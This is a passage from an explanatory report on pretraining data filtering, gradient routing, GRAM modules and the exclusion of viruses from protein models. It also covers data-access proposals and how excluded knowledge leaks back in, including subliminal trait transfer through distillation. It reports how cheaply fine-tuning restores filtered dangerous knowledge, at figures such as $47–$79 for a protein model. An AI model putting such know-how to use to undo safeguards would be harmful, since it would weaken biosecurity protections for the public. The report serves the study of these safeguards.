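Running a model with 9 billion parameters over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing depending on the words before and after it. On web pages its F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model. Their document classifier scored 0.94, but this doesn't show that it filters better, because flagging a medical document counts as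 fully correct even if half of the text in it is harmless.

### Comparing the two at equal loss

To compare filters fairly, one has to hold the damage to medicine constant and see which filter does less damage to biology. Rathi and Radford measured damage by the model's loss, the average of −log(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means worse predictions. They trained models with 521 million parameters at many thresholds, which filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology.

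They then trained the largest models to answer questions. Every filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology with token filtering. The methods differed more on open questions from the public. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers to be at most about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's, and document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal discussed temperatures below 10°C.

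### Effective compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computing power. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C_f reaches a loss L on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only C_b to reach the same L. Then:

- Effective compute slowdown = C_f / C_b.

To find C_b, the researchers trained models of several sizes on unfiltered data and plotted loss against compute. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, so they could read off the compute for any loss from the line.

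In an invented example, unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have medical losses of 5.00, 4.50, 4.05 and 3.65, so each tenfold increase cuts the loss by a tenth. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 4.50, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10, or 100.

An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters using about 1/30 of the compute, and as well as the token-filtered model of the same size using less than 1/7,000. When developers increase a model's size and its training text in proportion, compute grows with the square of the size. By that rule, the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with some 22 million.

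The figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it seems to come from extending the line beyond the models that the researchers trained. The smallest of those had 61 million parameters and, by the same rule, would have used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, well above 1/7,000. Loss also falls so slowly as compute grows that a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the ratio. In the example above, a slowdown of 100 corresponds to a loss only 23% higher. The test also favours token filtering, because Rathi and Radford removed non-medical tokens from the medical test text using the labelling method that had trained their filter. That leaves mostly the kind of token that the filter removes. Token filtering clearly did better than document filtering, but these problems make "more than 200 times better" a poor summary of the result.

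The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in filtered models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning ordinary language, which it can do without the excluded text. A larger model has already learned ordinary language, so more of its further progress depends on the subject itself. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but Roland and colleagues note that the measure is relative. In absolute terms, a bigger filtered model still predicts the excluded subject better than a smaller one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

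Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective.

### How much text restores the subject

Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is for someone with the weights to restore the knowledge, which the slowdown does not measure. They fine-tuned their models on PubMed articles until the models predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. At the largest model size, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as much, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

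*DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, repeated the comparison in November 2026 and added a method of its own. During pretraining on filtered data, it takes one step in every 50 in the wrong direction, adjusting the weights to make predictions on the most medical of the removed documents worse. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering |
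|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

Token filtering again outperformed document filtering, though by much less than in Rathi and Radford's largest models. All of these amounts are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. The fine-tuned models probably learned mostly how PubMed articles are written. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages and had no special practice with that style either, so its score was easy to match. Matching it is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered the excluded knowledge. On medical questions, the model with suppression stayed worse than the document-filtered model throughout fine-tuning,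 but by the end it was no worse than the token-filtered model.

### Wrong labels

Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, they randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

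A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold for removing data, because a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. However, stricter filters made models somewhat worse at everything.

Token filtering can work with imprecise labels. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents and gave every token inside the same label, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse. The researchers also trained strong classifiers on the output of weak ones. The strong classifier was more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying documents.

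Random flips are a fairly easy test, however, because real classifiers make systematic errors. A classifier may miss nearly everything on one branch of a subject because that branch uses unfamiliar vocabulary. A model could then learn all of that branch while its average loss on the subject stayed high.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions on the missing subject instead of making up answers. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token removal made this easier to teach, even though a model might seem to need knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. They fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals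 of ordinary ones. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

The researchers think that the model learns to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy when an entire vocabulary is missing. If so, the model should have trouble telling one excluded subject from another, and the researchers found this in their smallest models. Those trained with token filtering could separate medical from non-medical text, but they were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who excluded two subjects would have trouble teaching the model to treat them differently.

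### Gradient routing

Filtering fails when a label is missing, because the model then learns from the unlabelled text as it would from any other. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that tolerates missing labels better. For each batch of text, a training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks part of this calculation for chosen text, so that the text changes only a chosen part of the model. After training, the developer deletes that part.

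Gradient routing still trains the model on the data, so it doesn't satisfy an exclusion based on consent, copyright or illegality. It is an alternative to filtering only when the aim is to limit what the finished model can do.

The main attraction of gradient routing is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once part of a model specialises in a topic, related text apparently tends to change that part too, even without a label. In one experiment, they trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed what it learned from predicting the word "California" to one of the many numbers its layers pass along. They did this for no other word. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

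They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of those stories had labels, gradient routing removed the ability better than filtering did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the method to unwanted behaviour that models pick up in reinforcement learning.

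### Confining Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sorted the training text into three groups:

| Text | What the model uses to predict it | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | The whole model | Only the reserved part |
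| Confidently labelled as something else | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | The whole model | The whole model |

Training on the middle group teaches the model to manage without the reserved part, so that deleting it does little harm.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters trained on stories in English and Spanish. To imitate a classifier's misses, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. In effect, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models,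 although the largest was still very small. The method also made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it ended up about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

In the next, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, labelling articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Articles on medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so these labels miss a good deal. The researchers compared gradient masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and better at the neighbouring subjects than the broad filter did. Reaching the same loss on general subjects took about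 5% more compute than ordinary training.

After gradient masking, restoring the biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the broad filter. The narrow filter needed 85 million and RMU only 13 million. Gradient masking was therefore no harder to reverse than a broad filter, although it worked better with bad labels. The 92 million tokens are about two thirds of all the biology text in the original corpus, far more than in the medical experiments. One likely reason is that these models already knew how Wikipedia articles are written, so the fine-tuning had to teach them biology.

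### GRAM and its sixteen configurations

Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A company that wanted to give only vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic on GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a way to get several models with different gaps from a single training run.

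For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, it makes predictions using both its general weights and the virology module. Training updates the module on all of the virology text but updates the general weights on only some of it (about half in the main experiment). Freezing the general weights more often would isolate the subject better but make the model worse at virology when the module is on. During training on general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a module at random so that the model works equally well with or without it.

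In the main experiment, the model had 800 million parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens in each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four modules can be on or off, giving 16 configurations. The main comparison covers the configuration with no modules on and the four with a single module on.

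Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it reached the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as the fully trained ordinary one, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training. The ratio can't be compared with Rathi and Radford's slowdown, because the ratio is based on a single model's progress during training, while the slowdown compares finished models of different sizes.

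With full labels, GRAM was about as good as filtering at keeping the general and permitted subjects and removing the others. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five to produce five models. A simpler method did equally well. It trains one model on filtered data, then adds a small removable set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules on, whereas combining the adapters made the other model worse at everything.

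GRAM also did better than the filter and the adapter method when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. The other two methods treated the unlabelled half as general text, and their compute ratio on the subjects they were meant to remove was 0.85. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with all modules on, so that the relevant module could absorb it, and its ratio was 0.60. That is a clear improvement, but a model that predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training still has knowledge of the subject. The test also did not cover a classifier that consistently misses one kind of document, which the researchers list as an open question.

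They repeated the test with virology as the permitted subject at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed the other subjects more thoroughly, relative to an ordinary model, as size increased. The larger models also recovered less when the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing subjects. But the researchers used the same amount of fine-tuning text at every size, about half a million tokens, which was a much smaller share of a large model's training than of a small one's. An attacker with a larger model might use more text.

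These results measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it could help with a real task in virology or hacking. The researchers also don't know what post-training would do to the modules, since teaching the model to follow instructions might spread the confined knowledge into the general weights. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that GRAM has not been used in any of its production models and that the company is "not sure it ever will be."

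## Removing viruses from biological sequence models

A developer training a model on proteins or DNA can exclude viruses by looking up a label, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from and a standard taxonomy lists which organisms are viruses. This mostly avoids a problem with text filters, which have to infer each document's subject from its words and make mistakes that obscure how well exclusion itself works.

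A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter, so a language model can train on proteins as text. Many protein models learn to predict hidden letters from the rest of the sequence. DNA models train in a similar way on an alphabet of four letters, though some predict the next letter instead.

Evolution has removed most changes that stop a protein from working. A model that predicts the letters of a protein sequence well therefore learns something about which changes the protein can tolerate. Such models are useful for designing enzymes and interpreting mutations, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that they could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

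These models usually have open weights and are small enough to share and modify easily. The UK AI Security Institute's blog post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing the weights.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus-related data, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

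The company also trained an unfiltered model of the same size and tested how well each model predicted mutation effects that laboratories had already measured. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins and from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins.

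*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, including humans, out of the training data and reported that the model did poorly on human viruses as a result. When prompted to write the genome of an excluded virus, Evo 2 produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

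In a later experiment, several of the researchers from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) trained Evo 2 further on excluded viruses and improved some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability the extra training restored.

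These exclusions were voluntary, and other developers have decided differently. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically for studying viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans.

### The ESM-2 experiment

Maiwald and colleagues published a much more thorough test in October 2026. They trained 23 models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The data came from UniRef50, a database of about 50 million proteins, each chosen to represent a group of similar ones. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered data.

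The researchers used four filters, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones do:

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 0 | All viruses and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

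At 3 billion parameters, they could afford to test only the two widest filters.

More than 80% of the proteins that tier 0 removes are not viral. Tier 0 removes any protein that matches a viral one along at least 80% of its length, with at least 30% of the amino acids identical. Viruses and the organisms they infect pick up genes from each other, so a bacterial protein can closely resemble a viral one. The developer chooses the percentages, as with a classifier's threshold, and different percentages would remove a different set of proteins.

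The researchers still had to make some decisions that the taxonomy did not settle. Tiers 2 and 3 work by family, so if a database lists a human host for one virus, tier 3 removes the whole family, including viruses that infect only animals. The researchers also defined a narrower group for testing, based on official lists of controlled pathogens. They had to add nine entries by hand because the software could not match them to the taxonomy, and three more viruses because the database had no record that they infect people. Even expert labels have gaps, then, though these corrections are small compared with the errors of a text classifier.

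### Three tests of what the models know

The first test had the models do their training task, predicting hidden amino acids, on proteins held out of the training data. The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and calculated the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms (ln). A model that gave all 20 amino acids the same probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Each increase of one nat divides the probability the model typically gives the correct amino acid by about 2.7.

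In the second test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. The researchers used 31 sets of laboratory measurements from viral proteins and 186 from other proteins, each recording how well many altered versions of a protein worked. They calculated the rank correlation between these measurements and each model's predictions.

When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. In the third test, the researchers checked whether the model's internal activity showed which distant pairs were in contact, using 1,403 viral proteins and the same number of non-viral ones.

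### The effect of removing viruses

Excluding all viruses (tier 1) had these effects on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

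At the largest size, the filtered model typically assigned the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model did. The changes in mutation prediction are statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. The drop of 0.124 is close to the 0.11 that EvolutionaryScale measured with a different model and filter, which makes both results more credible.

On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, which means the probability typically given to the correct amino acid differed by less than 1%. Shape predictions for these proteins improved slightly at the two largest sizes. On viral proteins, the share of correct contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points at 3 billion parameters.

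Filtering has a larger effect on larger models because they learn more about viruses when unfiltered. The smallest unfiltered model had learned little about viruses, so removing viral sequences from the training data made almost no difference at that size. Going from the smallest size to the largest raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 and the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger language models.

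The benefit of the widest filter also grew with model size. Removing the non-viral relatives as well as the viruses made no measurable difference in the two smallest models, but raised the viral loss by a further 0.036 nats at 650 million parameters and 0.086 at 3 billion. It barely worsened performance on non-viral proteins, even though it removed nearly two million of them from the training data. A developer of a large protein model can therefore exclude a broad set of proteins related to viruses.

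The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance between training runs. They also stopped at 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 trained for 500,000. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have widened it.

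### What the average hides

In the 3-billion-parameter model with all viruses excluded from training, one viral family accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss on viral proteins, counting only families with at least 20 proteins in the test. The unfiltered model predicted this family best, so excluding viruses could remove more knowledge about it than about any other family.

The same family accounts for a little over half of the total drop in the mutation results, though it supplied only six of the 31 sets of viral measurements. The correlation for those six sets fell by 0.342 on average, compared with about 0.07 for the other 25. The researchers could not be confident that filtering had made predictions worse for any other single family, but some families had too few sets of measurements to show whether there was an effect.

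The same filter could therefore have looked much stronger or much weaker if tested on a different mix of viruses. Excluding a category also cannot remove an ability that the unfiltered model never had. A developer worried about particular pathogens would need to test them separately, because a filter could lower the model's average performance across all viruses without affecting its performance on those pathogens.

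The tests also do not measure danger directly. Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet links a change in these scores to the model's risk of misuse.

### Why the loss was cheaper to reverse than in language models

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the viral sequences they had removed. At every model size, this returned average performance on hidden amino acids and on mutations to the level of the unfiltered models. They estimate that the retraining cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model. By the same calculation, it cost about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and much less for smaller ones. The retraining also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. As a precaution, the researchers did not publish their models, their filtered data or the code for this step.

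They suggest that the cost of retraining could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, a model 100 times larger than their largest would cost between about $5,000 and $8,000 to retrain. That would deter some people, but it is far less than it would cost to train such a model in the first place.

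The filter in *Deep Ignorance* resisted retraining better. The filtered language models still scored below the unfiltered model after O'Brien and colleagues retrained them. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this retraining cost about $50, nearly the same as for the largest protein model, so the price of computing doesn't explain the difference.

Much of this difference is probably due to the data. The protein models were later trained on every viral sequence that the tier 1 filter had removed, while the language models were trained on a collection of papers much smaller than the 35 million documents their filter had removed. Viral sequences are also mostly public and already labelled by taxonomy, which makes them easy both to exclude and to find again, whereas no such catalogue exists of everything written about a dangerous subject.

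The experiments also differed in the amount of training and the difficulty of the task. During recovery, the largest protein model trained on about three to four times as many tokens as the language models, which might have caught up with more training. The protein models also trained on the same task that the main test measured, filling in hidden amino acids, while the language models had the harder task of learning facts from papers and using them to answer exam questions. The difference in tasks can't be the whole explanation, though, because the protein models also recovered their ability to predict mutations without training on that task.

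The findings also differ on the effect of model size. Larger protein models needed more data for recovery, even as a share of their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found otherwise in language models. One possible reason is that the protein models were all pretrained on the same amount of data, whereas developers often pretrain larger language models on more, which makes any fixed amount of retraining data a smaller share.

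Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is selective but not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. Their results offer some support for controlling data. When they excluded only some virus families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, so it had not made up for the missing data by learning from other viruses.

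### Proposals for graded access to data

Two related publications in 2026 proposed restricting the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, in the journal *Science*, calls on governments and research funders to limit access to a narrow set of pathogen data. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a statement after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues set out a system with five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Maiwald and Oliver Crook, a senior author of the ESM-2 study, are among its authors, so the study's favourable view of data controls comes partly from people who helped propose them.

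The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
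| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, which lets them analyse patient records without downloading them. Under the proposal, a scientist could train a model there but could not take the weights out if the training data were highly hazardous. Large models might need special computing clusters, which existing systems generally lack.

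Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would apply to all scientists, including those in private companies. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to a separate body.

Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their "best guess" about what to exclude. The levels would give them a common standard. Pannu and co-authors also argue that if the data needed to reverse a filter were hard to get, developers could release open models with less worry.

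However, the proposal covers only new data, so existing viral sequences, including those used in the ESM-2 experiment, would remain public. According to the proposal, the data most useful for misuse will probably be laboratory measurements of how viruses behave, many of which nobody has made yet. That is plausible, because a genome alone doesn't show how well a virus spreads. But the proposal acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way.

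A companion approach is to restrict access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes stricter user checks for riskier tools. This would not depend on keeping data scarce, but it can't cover models whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Objections from open science

Open data let scientists check each other's work and build on it without asking permission. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises both frameworks but asks how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, and vaccine developers started working from it almost immediately.

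Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. This answers much of the objection if someone can lift them within hours. But early data may be needed to show that an outbreak is significant, so a rule that waits for confirmation could delay the work when it is most urgent. The exemption also doesn't cover research done between outbreaks, such as preparing vaccines for viruses that have not yet spread.

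Another reason for concern comes from human genetic data, where committees at the US National Institutes of Health decide who gets access. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They propose deadlines and an appeals process to avoid these problems. They also acknowledge that secure computing is expensive and ask Congress to fund a shared platform, because small laboratories could not afford their own.

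The boundaries of the levels are also unclear. Bloomfield and colleagues define each restricted level as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, even though they criticise existing US rules on dangerous research as too vague for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated". They leave the proposed board to replace this wording with objective criteria, such as named virus families and amounts of data. Until it does, two laboratories could classify the same dataset differently.

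According to the paper, the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The paper predicts that countries will agree because none benefits from spreading dangerous capabilities. But countries could disagree about which data are dangerous, and a dataset that one of them allows online is available to model developers everywhere.

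## How excluded knowledge comes back through related data

Filters and access controls act on items in the excluded category. Even if a filter caught them all, a model could still gain some of the excluded knowledge from the remaining data. Permitted documents contain traces of it, and several together may imply a fact that none states. A model can also combine two permitted concepts to reach an excluded one, or learn from data that another model produced. A capable enough model might work out the missing facts from general science.

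### Traces inside permitted documents

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which it released in 2019, on about 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. Its developers had removed pages that were not in English, so they were surprised that it could translate a little French, as Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. A language detector found only about 10 MB of French in the training text, about a 500th of what other researchers were using to build translation systems without paired sentences. Some of it was inside English pages, including one that quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought the French "parfum" somewhat better.

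The researchers tested GPT-2 by showing it a few sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many runs of words a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several early systems designed for the task but was far below the 33.5 of the best one at the time.

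The model translated French into English better than English into French because it already wrote English well. It only had to recognise enough French words to guess what a sentence was about. The same could happen with an excluded scientific subject, since a model trained on related science needs fewer hints to interpret a stray sentence about that subject.

Ten megabytes of text is also well over a million words. A share of the data that was negligible in 2019 can be enough to learn from in a corpus of today's size. If one part in 4,000 of a 10-trillion-token corpus were French, the model would train on about 2.5 billion French tokens, or roughly 10 GB. That is about twice the size of the French collections that Radford and colleagues used for comparison.

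French is easier to learn from traces, however, because its common words recur constantly and writers who quote a French phrase in an English article often translate it. A technical detail about a pathogen may appear only once, without explanation. The filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance* are better evidence about that kind of knowledge. Their keyword filter let through any document with only one listed term, so traces certainly remained. The models still did about as well as guessing when the researchers scored each answer separately, so the traces were not enough to teach models of that size the missing subject.

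### Inference across documents

A model can also learn a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave only the distance or direction between the coded city and a known one. One example put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. Many places are that far from Sydney, but only Paris fits a few such distances together. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

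They then asked which city each code name stood for. Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked what people eat in the city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models wrote out no reasoning. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models had probably made the inference during training.

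Other tasks required the model to pool even more examples. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned each model on flips of one of these coins, with one flip per training example, then asked it about the coin's bias. The researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities in the model's answers for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of a simple function, such as x + 14, could often write its definition, but they struggled with more complex functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

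These conditions were favourable because the training data contained little except the relevant clues, which in most of the tasks referred to their subject by the same code name. In an ordinary corpus, the clues to an excluded fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents and might use different terms. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about dangerous subjects. Current models are much stronger, so the success rates from 2024 probably understate what they could do.

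A more lasting limit is that GPT-3.5's pretraining data already covered Paris, including its location and food, so the model only had to link the code name to the city. The same limit applies to an experiment cited in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). After being trained only to choose risky options, a model could describe itself as risky, but it had learned the concept of risk before that training. A filtered model would have to assemble the missing fact, because its weights would contain no complete description of it. The function task is closer to this situation, and the models did it less reliably.

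### Combining permitted concepts

An image model that has seen many avocados and many armchairs can draw an armchair shaped like an avocado, even if no picture in its training data shows one. This ability is useful, but it also lets a model produce combinations that its developer wants to prevent. Child-safety guidance recommends that developers keep some lawful categories of images apart, because a model trained on them together could combine them into illegal material.

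A filter that judges images one at a time can't enforce such a rule, since each image is acceptable by itself. The developer has to choose which of the two concepts to leave out, and accept that the model will do poorly on lawful requests involving that concept. Alternatively, the developer can train separate models, each with only one of the concepts.

Language models can also combine material they learned separately, though the effect is modest in the best measurement. In the function experiment, GPT-3.5 learned several functions independently, and Treutlein and colleagues then tested it on combinations of two functions. The models beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another and by 20% when adding or subtracting two functions, even after practising both kinds of combination on other functions.

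### Data written by another model

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it can pass on more than the developer intends. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps:

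1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Fine-tune the student on those sequences.
4. Ask the student about animals.

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favours cats becomes more likely to favour cats itself, even after researchers filter the data to remove any reference to the trait. Cloud and colleagues saw this effect when the teacher and student shared a starting model, but not when they began from independent random weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a direction in the model's internal activity. The teacher's trait shifts its activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces, and a student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic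 Distillation* (2026) adds that the numbers lead to the same trait in the student only if its internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's, which is why a shared starting point matters.

More recent work shows that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students that had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

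| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
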